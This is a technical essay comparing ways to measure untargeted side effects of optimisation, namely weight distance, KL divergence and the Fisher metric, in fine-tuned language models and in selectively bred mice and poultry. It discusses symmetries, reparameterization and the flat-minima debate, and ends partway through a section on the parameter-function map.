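# Measuring untargeted change in parameters or in behaviour: trained networks and evolved organisms

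## Untargeted change, and the two places where it can be measured

Training a neural network and breeding an animal are both optimising processes that change a system step by step to improve it by some criterion. The criterion covers only part of what the system does, and the rest can change too. *Untargeted change*, or side effect, is any change outside the training objective or the selection pressure, whether harmful, welcome or trivial. We can measure it by comparing the system's parameters before and after, meaning the network's weights or the organism's DNA sequence. We can also compare its behaviour, meaning the network's outputs or the organism's observable traits, but this often gives a different result.

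### A language model and a mouse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of such a model on a narrower task, after its general training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one set of runs they used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to answers from an outside source, in this case the correct answers of a larger model. Accuracy on Countdown rose by 25.5 percentage points, but accuracy on five other tests, including the general-knowledge exam MMLU, fell by an average of 36.4 points. The model's win rate against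 GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored well. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on Countdown with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL method that grades each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model gained 60.4 points on the puzzle, and its average on the other five tests rose by half a point, so the puzzle itself did not cause the earlier drop.

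Side effects can also be improvements, which makes them harder to add up. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions raised its average on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 49.8. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, its average fell from 45.7 to 21.1. Its score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7 to 68.6, although it had not been trained to plan. In a signed average over all the tests, the planning gain would offset much of the conversational loss, while an average of absolute changes would count the gain as damage.

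Among animal studies, the Longshanks experiment is unusually clean. The breeders founded two selected lines from a genetically diverse stock of laboratory mice. In every generation they mated the males and females with the longest tibia (shinbone) relative to the cube root of body mass. In a third line, the control, they picked the parents at random. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* reports that after 20 generations the tibia was 12.7% and 13.1% longer in the two selected lines, while body mass had fallen by 1.5% and 3.7%, respectively.

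Other bones had lengthened too. In the mice studied in *Gait changes in a line of mice artificially selected for longer limbs*, the tibia was 14.3% longer than in control mice, the femur 7.4% longer and the humerus, a bone of the foreleg, about 12.5% longer. The skull had also changed shape, becoming longer from front to back, narrower across the cheekbones and lower in the vault, though *Selection for increased tibia length in mice alters skull shape* describes this change as small compared with those that single mutations can cause in a mouse's skeleton.

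The skull is a better example of untargeted change than body mass. A lighter mouse with the same shinbone length ranks higher on the breeders' criterion, so selection favoured some weight loss.

Some untargeted changes in farm animals are more harmful. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (Van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes how breeders who focused on growth neglected fertility, health and welfare. A meta-analysis by Van der Most and colleagues, cited in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, found that selection for faster growth in poultry had a large negative effect on immune function. This effect is dependable enough for selection to be used as a research method. *Assessment of trade-offs between feed efficiency, growth-related traits, and immune activity* (Zerjal, Härtle and colleagues, 2021) recommends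 artificial selection as a way to find trade-offs, because strong selection on one trait can reveal unplanned changes in others.

### Parameters, behaviour and the map between them

For measurement, a network with $d$ weights can be treated as a list of $d$ numbers, written $\theta$. Each possible list is a point in *parameter space*, which for Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion dimensions. Given a prompt $x$, the network returns a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The full mapping from inputs to outputs is a function, and the set of all such functions is *function space*. The *parameter–function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. Training changes the weights, and users observe the resulting function.

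Biologists similarly distinguish *genotype*, the inherited sequence, from *phenotype*, the observable traits and behaviour that the sequence helps to produce. The *genotype–phenotype map* is the rule by which genotypes produce phenotypes in given environments. Differences in environment can therefore bias comparisons of phenotype. For example, the first generation of Longshanks mice ate a different diet from later generations, which partly biased the comparison of tibia length with body mass over the experiment.

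The training objectives show why untargeted change is the normal case. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training lowers these quantities. The responses $y$ come from an external source $\pi_\beta$ in SFT and from the model $\pi$ itself in RL, where the advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward for a response, normalised against the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. Both averages run over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. Neither formula refers directly to prompts outside that set, but the model uses the same weights to answer them, so its answers there can drift. Some RL recipes add a penalty for moving away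 from the starting model, but this penalty is usually also computed over the training prompts. Similarly, the Longshanks criterion includes the shinbone and body mass but not the skull.

### How to put a number on a difference

A *metric* is a rule that assigns a distance $d(a,b)$ to any two points. The distance must never be negative, must be zero only when $a$ and $b$ are the same point, and must be the same in both directions. The distance from $a$ to $c$ must also be no greater than the distance from $a$ to any third point $b$ plus the distance from $b$ to $c$.

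For weights, the usual metrics come from norms. Write $\Delta\theta$ for the list of changes, one per weight, between the model before and the model after training. The *L1 norm* adds up their absolute sizes, and the *L2 norm* is ordinary straight-line length:

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_1=\sum_i|\Delta\theta_i|, \qquad \|\Delta\theta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\Delta\theta_i)^2}$$

The choice between the L1 and L2 norms can change the result of a comparison. Suppose one training run changes a single weight by 1, and another changes a million weights by 0.001 each. Both changes have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1,000. One person could therefore correctly report that the two runs moved equally far, and another that the second moved a thousand times further.

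Functions can have distances too. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, give two networks $f$ and $g$ the same inputs and average the squared difference between their outputs:

$$\|f-g\|^2=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|^2\,\big]\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|^2$$

In their tests on image classifiers, a few hundred inputs were generally enough to estimate the distance between two networks to within a few percent, even though function space has infinitely many dimensions. But the distance is an average over a chosen distribution of inputs, so it is zero for two networks that agree on everything the distribution can produce, even if they differ wildly elsewhere. The few hundred examples show how far apart the networks are only on inputs of that kind, and adding more of the same kind won't reveal differences on other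 inputs.

Language models output probabilities, and for these researchers mostly use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a model that answers a question with "yes" at probability 0.9 and "no" at 0.1, and suppose that after fine-tuning the two stand at 0.5 each. Then

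$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}\,\|\,\text{after})=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

The two orders give different numbers, so KL divergence is not a metric. The L2 distance between the same two pairs of probabilities is 0.57 in either direction. The difference between the two KL values can be much larger. If fine-tuning had reduced the probability of "no" to zero, KL(before‖after) would be infinite and KL(after‖before) only about 0.11 nats.

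The distribution written first supplies the samples for the average, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Papers use the common labels "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so it is safer to write the order out. Chen and colleagues use "forward" when the ideal policy for the new task comes first, while Shenfeld and colleagues use it when the model from before fine-tuning comes first.

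### The case for each measure

Parameter distance counts every weight, so it includes changes that nobody thought to test for. It is easy to compute by subtracting one file of weights from another. It also needs no decision about which abilities matter, so two researchers with the same two files and the same norm will get the same number. However, Benjamin and colleagues point out that people ultimately care about the input–output function, and that parameter change may be a poor proxy for it. Huan and colleagues go further and state that large weight updates may leave outputs unchanged, while slight ones can shift a network's internal activity a great deal, though they offer this as a premise for their own method and do not test it. The distance also depends on the coordinates used to describe the network, which would be a problem even if the proxy worked well in practice.

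Behavioural distance is based on things people care about, such as an MMLU score or the length of a femur, so it is easy to interpret. But somebody has to choose a *test panel*, the set of inputs, tasks, traits or environments on which to measure change. Shenfeld and colleagues consider it infeasible to measure how far a large model has shifted on its past tasks, because the set of those tasks is "vast or even unbounded". The list of traits one could measure in a mouse is no shorter. A breeder who had only weighed the Longshanks mice would have seen a change of a few percent and missed the changes in their skulls.

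Researchers must also choose units, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Tibia length increased by 12.7% (5.27 standard deviations) in one Longshanks line and by 13.1% (4.81 standard deviations) in the other.

The distinction matters because the two measures don't always rise and fall together. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports both for the same training runs. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, was trained on Countdown with either GRPO or *evolution strategies* (ES), which test random perturbations of the weights and average them according to the reward each one earned. Both methods raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 75%. The L2 norm of the weight change was 87.28 under ES and 1.00 under GRPO, yet MMLU accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.0% under both. On Countdown, the KL divergence, KL(trained ‖ original), was 0.21 nats under ES and 0.38 under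 GRPO, but results varied too much between repeated runs to conclude much from the difference.

By weight distance, ES had changed the model 87 times as much as GRPO, but MMLU accuracy was about the same under both. This result alone is not enough reason to discard weight distance. When Hoy and colleagues trained the same models on three more tasks, MMLU accuracy fell to 73.8% under ES but ended at 78.3% under GRPO, while the ratio of the two weight changes rose only from 87 to 94. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a smaller model on Countdown alone, and there both measures showed more change under ES. The weight change was about a thousand times larger than under GRPO, and performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, dropped by roughly 10% while GRPO's held steady. Perhaps a large weight change is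 a sign that behaviour may shift, on some test and after enough training, but not a measure of how far it has shifted.

Even if such a link were reliable within one model, it would not give us a way to compare that model with one that has a different number of weights. Comparing it with a mouse is harder still, because a genome has no L2 norm until someone chooses how to represent DNA as numbers. Which number can be called the size of a side effect, and between which systems can it be compared?

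## Why weight distance depends on how the network is written down

Weight distance can be large when a network's behaviour has not changed at all, and small when the behaviour has collapsed. A network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights is enough to show both:

$$f(x)=b\cdot\max(0,\;a x)$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, is a common component of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With $(a,b)=(1,1)$, the network returns $x$ for every positive input. Moving the weights to $(10,\,0.1)$ covers an L2 distance of about 9.04 but doesn't change the network's outputs, because $10\times 0.1$ is still 1. Moving them from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ covers a distance of only 1 but makes the network return zero for every input.

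The move to $(10,\,0.1)$ is possible because of a *symmetry*, a change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged. Distances can also change under *reparameterization*, which means writing the same family of functions in other coordinates, such as the logarithms of the weights. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish symmetry, which moves a network within one parameter space, from reparameterization, which connects two parameter spaces that describe the same functions. A remedy for one problem does not necessarily help with the other.

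### Different weights, same function

The rescaling trick works in ReLU networks of any size. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that $\max(0,\alpha z)=\alpha\max(0,z)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and all those of the next by $1/\alpha$ therefore leaves every output unchanged. In a deeper network, each layer can have its own positive factor, provided that the factors multiply to 1. Infinitely many networks therefore compute the same function, and their weights can be arbitrarily far apart.

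Rescaling also changes how far the weights must move to damage the network. The weights $(1000,\,0.001)$ give the same function as $(1,1)$, but silencing the network by reducing $b$ to zero takes a step of 0.001 instead of 1.

Reordering hidden units can also change the weights without changing the function. With two hidden units, the network is $f(x)=b_1\max(0,a_1x)+b_2\max(0,a_2x)$, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. If the first unit has weights $(1,1)$ and the second has $(-2,3)$, swapping them changes all four weights and gives an L2 distance of 5.1. A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ orderings, or about $10^{215}$ for 128 units.

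Two networks that start from different random weights need not have matching units in the same positions, so part of the distance between them may only reflect the order of their units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) present three algorithms that reorder the hidden units of one network to match a reference network. They applied the method to ResNets, a common type of image classifier, trained independently on the image collection CIFAR-10. After reordering, they found no barrier of higher loss (the error that training reduces) along the straight line between the two networks' weights.

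They also give a counterexample to the idea that reordering is always enough. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), their results covered only networks with one kind of internal normalization and 16 or 32 times the usual width, though later work relaxed the normalization condition. A matching algorithm can also miss the best order, so the distance measured after alignment is an upper limit on the distance under the best order.

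Language models, which use an architecture called the transformer, have further symmetries. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that transformers have richer symmetries than rescaling. One of these is in *attention*, the component that relates the words of a text to one another. In basic attention, two of the weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, affect the result only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-\top}$ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have 128 columns, $M$ has 16,384 entries to choose.

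The mathematical remedy is to treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point in a *quotient space*. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) develops this approach for transformers. In the one-unit network, when $a$ is positive, the function depends only on the product $c=ab$. Measured by $c$, the move from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ has length 0, as it should, because it leaves the function unchanged. The move from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, which changes the function, has length 1.

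But the symmetry doesn't require measuring the move in $c$, and on the scale of $\log c$, the move to zero is infinitely long. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the symmetries and then puts a fixed metric on the remaining space, so someone still has to choose that metric. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives its metric from the function the network computes, which ties the choice to behaviour.

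### The same function in other coordinates

Suppose that a model has a single parameter, which sets the probability $p$ that it answers "yes". One researcher records $p$ itself. Another records the log-odds, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which carry the same information. They compare two training runs:

| Move in $p$ | Distance in probability | Distance in log-odds | KL(old ‖ new), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
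| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0.144 |

The first run moved slightly further than the second when measured in probability, but the second moved almost six times as far as the first when measured in log-odds. No symmetry is involved, since each value of $p$ gives a different model. Both researchers get the same KL divergence for each run because it depends only on the two output distributions.

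To see where the disagreement comes from, it helps to write the ruler down as well as the coordinates. For small steps, a metric is a matrix $G$ that gives a step $\delta\theta$ the squared length $\delta\theta^\top G\,\delta\theta$. Ordinary L2 distance uses the identity matrix, $G=I$. Now introduce new coordinates $\psi$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial\theta_i/\partial\psi_j$. A small step $\delta\psi$ in the new coordinates is the step $\delta\theta=J\,\delta\psi$ in the old ones, so

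$$\delta\theta^\top G\,\delta\theta=(J\,\delta\psi)^\top G\,(J\,\delta\psi)=\delta\psi^\top\big(J^\top G J\big)\,\delta\psi$$

The length stays the same if $G$ becomes $J^\top GJ$ in the new coordinates. For the yes-or-no model, $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, so the probability researcher's metric $G=1$ becomes $[p(1-p)]^2$ in log-odds. A small step in log-odds then counts for 0.25 of its length at $p=0.5$ and 0.09 of its length at $p=0.9$. The steps from $z=2.20$ to $z=4.60$ add up to 0.09, the same as on the probability scale. The log-odds researcher got 2.40 by using $G=1$ in log-odds too, which changes the metric as well as the notation.

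Kristiadi and colleagues show that any metric gives the same lengths in all coordinates, provided that one states it and transforms it by this rule. Inconsistencies appear when people leave the identity matrix out of their formulas because it seems to do nothing, and then forget to transform it. The complaint about plain L2 distance should therefore be that it gives equal importance to every weight as stored in the file, rather than the usual one that it "is not invariant". Anyone can reproduce an L2 distance from the file, but that is no evidence that equal importance is right for measuring side effects.

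Even with a stated metric, weights that compute the same function can be far apart. Under the identity metric on $(a,b)$, for example, the points $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ give identical functions but are 9.04 apart in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues leave this symmetry problem to future work.

Such changes of coordinates are common in machine learning. *Weight normalization*, for example, stores a list of weights as a length and a direction. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network with ordinary weights, rewrote it in this form, and computed an approximate marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models, both times. The network computed the same function in both forms, and the part of the score that comes from the loss was −143.4 in both. But the total was −212.7 with ordinary weights and −227.1 with weight normalization, a difference that could change whether the network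 scores above or below a rival model.

### The dispute over flat minima

Researchers had already argued about both problems while studying how well networks perform on new data. Training usually ends near a *minimum* of the loss, a weight setting where no small change to the weights reduces the loss further. A minimum is *flat* if the loss stays low when the weights shift a little, and *sharp* if it rises quickly. One hypothesis, which Dinh and colleagues trace to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, is that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. Flatness is defined by how much the loss changes for a given change in weights, so it depends on weight distance and has the same problems.

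If the one-unit network is trained on a single example, $x=1$ with target 1, its squared-error loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. A standard measure of sharpness is the trace of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum of this loss, the trace is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$. The network computes the same function at both points, but the second is about fifty times sharper by this measure.

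Dinh and colleagues prove general versions for ReLU networks. Given any minimum with a non-zero Hessian and any chosen number, they show that an equivalent minimum has a largest curvature above that number. Another definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, fails because that volume is infinite at every minimum they consider. A third definition uses the worst loss within a fixed radius. They shrink one layer until a network with constant output falls within that radius, as in the example of $(1000,\,0.001)$. They also argue separately that a suitable reparameterization, or change of coordinates, can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one or the reverse.

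Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, object that this second argument compares two parameter spaces as if the same measure applied to both, when each space has its own. This is a fair reply about coordinates, and close to what Kristiadi and colleagues say, but it doesn't answer the argument from rescaling, which involves only the original space.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) give a practical correction for rescaling in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. They multiply the curvature of a layer by the squared norm of its weights. If rescaling makes the weights ten times larger, their curvature becomes a hundred times smaller, and the product stays the same. They trained a small image classifier, LeNet5, with four ways of setting the initial weights and four batch sizes, nine times each. The better of their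 two main measures correlated at 0.91 with the *generalization gap*, the difference between the loss on test data and on training data.

They then rescaled the layers of the trained networks by random factors between 5 and 25. Their own measures did not change, but the correlation of the measures based only on the Hessian became very weak.

The old measures were of some use before that artificial rescaling. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) cites a large empirical study in which flatness measures predicted generalization better than the alternatives. Training does not pick at random among equivalent sets of weights, so a measure that depends on the coordinates can still predict well among networks trained in similar ways, though it can fail among networks that were not. The same is probably true of weight distance.

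Even when flatness is well defined, it may be linked to generalization only under certain conditions. Petzka and colleagues derive the link by assuming that the data are representative and that small changes in a network's internal features do not change the correct label. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings in which flatness provably implies generalization and others in which the flattest networks do not generalize. In one such case, algorithms that reduce sharpness still produce networks that generalize, so flatness can't be the whole explanation there.

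In September 2026, Miyagawa rebuilt part of the theory after removing the symmetries. His theorem concerns *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of examples. If SGD is stable near a solution that fits the training data exactly, the symmetry-free flatness measure is at most $2B/\eta$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ the step size. He checked the bound on a network with ten hidden units trained on 25 examples, and it held in all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size. The experiment is far too small to show whether the bound is informative for a language model.

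### A weight distance that comes from the outputs

Dinh and colleagues suggest that the flatness argument went wrong because flatness depends on the coordinates, while the KL divergence used in its original justification does not. One can instead derive a distance on the weights from KL divergence.

Write $p_\theta$ for the output distribution of a network with weights $\theta$, and consider $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})$ for a small change $\delta$. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) goes through the expansion. At $\delta=0$ the divergence is zero. Its slope there is also zero, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ under $p_\theta$ vanishes. The first term that remains is quadratic:

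$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. It gives large weight to directions in which a small step changes the output probabilities a lot, and no weight to directions in which the step doesn't change them. The Fisher distance of a small step $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^\top F\delta}$. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) points out that this is approximately the square root of twice the KL divergence. The two orders of KL agree at this level of approximation.

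A bell curve shows why such a correction is useful. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) illustrates how the same shift of the mean gives a larger KL divergence when the curve is narrow. For a shift of 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 1 and 50 nats if it is 0.1, although the L2 distance between the means is 1 in both cases.

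*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) proves that $F$ follows the transformation rule for metrics, so the length of a small step is the same in any coordinates. In the yes-or-no model, $F$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$ in probability and $p(1-p)$ in log-odds. For the move from 0.5 to 0.6, the quadratic formula gives 0.020 nats in probability and 0.021 in log-odds, against a true value of 0.020.

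The move from 0.90 to 0.99 is too large for the approximation. The formula gives 0.045 nats in probability and 0.259 in log-odds, while the true value is 0.144, so Fisher distance computed in one large step depends on the coordinates. Splitting the move into tiny steps, computing $F$ afresh at each and adding up the lengths avoids this. The totals are then 0.20 for the first move and 0.44 for the second in either coordinate system. In a network with many weights, however, many paths connect two settings, and the total depends on the path taken.

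The formula can fail for large steps along a symmetry. If the one-unit network has normally distributed output noise with variance 1, the formula at $(1,1)$ correctly gives zero for a tiny step that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount. But it gives a value about 66 times larger for the jump to $(10,\,0.1)$ than for the jump to $(1,0)$, even though the first leaves the network's behaviour unchanged and the second stops it responding to its input.

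A matrix that assigns zero length to some steps is *singular*. Kristiadi and colleagues note that this is normal in networks with many more weights than they need, and that $F$ is then not strictly a valid metric. The zeros are partly useful for measuring behaviour, since steps that preserve the function should have no length. But optimisers that use $F$ need to invert it, so engineers commonly add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. The squared length then becomes $\delta^\top F\delta+\lambda\|\delta\|^2$, which again depends partly on plain L2 distance.

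$F$ can also be zero for a change that alters the network's behaviour, because $F$, like the function distance of Benjamin and colleagues, is an average over chosen inputs. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, explains that researchers often replace the true input distribution with a sample of training inputs. Suppose the sample for the one-unit network contains only negative numbers. With $a=1$ the output is zero on all of them, so $F$ is zero everywhere and setting $b$ to zero seems harmless. A distance in parameter space that weights its directions by behaviour therefore needs a test panel too.

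One can estimate $\delta^\top F\delta$ for a large model without building $F$, which for eight billion weights would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. The quantity equals the average of $(\delta\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta)^2$, which can be estimated from sampled outputs. Whether it predicts forgetting in real fine-tuning runs has to be tested separately.

Researchers disagree about how special the Fisher metric is. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* describes it as essentially the only metric that makes the direction of steepest improvement independent of the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues reply that any metric does so if one transforms it properly, and that the Fisher metric is not the only one that standard software transforms properly by default. Other distances between outputs also give matrices of this kind. For example, the squared difference in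 outputs that Benjamin and colleagues used leads to the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, the average of $A^\top A$, where $A$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The better reason to choose the Fisher metric is that its lengths can be interpreted as output change in nats.

### Two models from one starting point

Plain L2 distance is easiest to defend when two models are fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained model, which is also the case that matters most in practice. Both files list the same weights in the same order and units. Fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps and does not deliberately reorder hidden units. *Mode Combinability* recounts that researchers first found straight-line paths of low loss between networks with a shared initialization, and only later between independently initialized ones, with the help of reordering. Most of the examples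 above against L2 involve rescaling or rewriting a network by hand, which a training run would not do.

Plain gradient descent also depends on the same coordinates, because it uses L2 distance. As Martens explains, it steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of L2 distance. A different distance measure would give a different direction.

In one idealised case this makes L2 an exact measure of change in function space. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, discuss the *kernel regime*, in which a very wide network behaves as if its outputs were a linear function of its weights. The matrix $A$ of output derivatives then stays constant during training. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions of the form $\Delta\theta=A^\top u$, so the outputs on the training examples change by $\Delta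 g=A\Delta\theta=Ku$, with $K=AA^\top$. It follows that

$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2=u^\top AA^\top u=u^\top Ku=\Delta g^\top K^{-1}\Delta g$$

The right-hand side contains only output changes and the fixed matrix $K$, but because $K$ is inverted, output changes of equal size can count very differently depending on their direction. If $K$ has the values 100 and 0.01 along two directions of output change, a change of 1 in the first needs a weight distance of 0.1, and an equal change in the second needs 10. L2 distance therefore measures how hard it was for gradient descent to produce the change, which need not match how noticeable the change is.

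Useful networks generally leave the kernel regime. They learn new internal features, so $A$ changes during training and the equation no longer holds. Whittle and colleagues study the effect through *regularisers*, penalties added to the loss. One common regulariser penalises the squared L2 distance from the starting weights. In the kernel regime, a vanishingly weak version of this penalty leads to the same solution as gradient descent without it. They prove that in a wide network that learns features, the two solutions differ even as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

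Many weight settings fit the training examples equally well, and the one closest to the starting weights in a straight line is generally not the one that gradient descent reaches along its curved path. In a two-weight example, $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$ with target 1 at $x=1$, gradient descent with very small steps from $(2,0)$ ends near $(2.06,\,0.49)$, while the closest solution is near $(2.11,\,0.47)$. Both solutions compute the same function, $f(x)=x$. In a larger network, weight changes that leave the training outputs unchanged can still drastically change the outputs on new inputs, which is where one looks for side effects.

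As a replacement, the paper proposes a penalty on distance along the curved surface that training follows. Calculating that distance takes too much computation for large networks, so the paper also offers *arc ridge*, which penalises the squared length of the path that training actually took. It tests arc ridge on two pretrained models, one retrained to guess ages from photographs and the other to predict scores from reviews. At high strengths, the straight-line penalty made test errors rise sharply, and arc ridge did much less harm. At low strengths, the penalties performed about equally well. These experiments test L2 as something to minimise during training, so they are only indirect evidence about its use as a measurement afterwards.

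A shared start has a simpler weakness, even with ideal gradient descent, because the distance a researcher reports depends on which of several equivalent versions of the starting model was used. If the one-unit network has to learn to return $2x$ instead of $x$, training from $(1,1)$ ends at about $(1.41,\,1.41)$, an L2 distance of 0.59. Training from the equivalent start $(10,\,0.1)$ ends near $(10,\,0.2)$, a distance of 0.10. Both distances accurately describe how far the weights moved, although the two runs begin with the same function and end with the same function.

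Comparing only runs from the same copy removes that ambiguity, but equal distances from it can still have unequal effects. From $(1,1)$, raising both weights by 0.1 increases the output by 21%, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 reduces it by 1%, though the L2 distance is 0.14 in both cases. If both runs use similar data and the same optimiser, they may favour similar directions, and a larger distance may then go with a larger change in behaviour. There is less reason to expect this with different optimisers, since even two gradient-based methods can use different metrics. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's step using the past sizes of its gradient, and Kristiadi and colleagues treat this as a metric other than the identity. For a model trained with Adam, one therefore can't defend L2 distance as the optimiser's own metric.

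## From weight change to behaviour change in trained networks

How much a weight change alters behaviour depends on the parameter–function map. In very small networks, researchers can explore this map by drawing weights at random and recording the resulting functions. In larger networks, they follow particular training runs and compare how far the weights move with how much the outputs change or how much the network forgets.

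### Some functions fill more of parameter space than others

A *perceptron*, a network without hidden units, can be small enough to work out which function each setting of its weights produces. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise. Its two weights can take infinitely many values, but it can compute only six functions. If both weights are positive, it outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. If both are negative, it always outputs 0. If their signs differ, the function also depends on which weight is larger in absolute size, which gives four more functions. When both weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, the first two functions each have probability 1/4 and the other four each have probability 1/8.

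Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, prove that if a perceptron of this kind has $n$ inputs and its weight distribution is symmetric around zero, the number of input patterns for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $2^n-1$. With seven inputs, each number has probability 1/128. Only one function never outputs 1, so it has probability 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one pattern, and they share a probability of 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for about half of the patterns, so each of those is, on average, much less likely.

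Hidden layers allow many more functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. It has about 2,000 weights and can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions of its inputs. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fitted *Zipf's law*, under which the function of rank $r$ has probability

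$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128}\approx 3.4\times10^{38}$$

Under this formula, the most common function takes up about 1.1% of parameter space, and the rarest takes up about 39 orders of magnitude less. Ten billion samples can directly reveal only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their tables of outputs.

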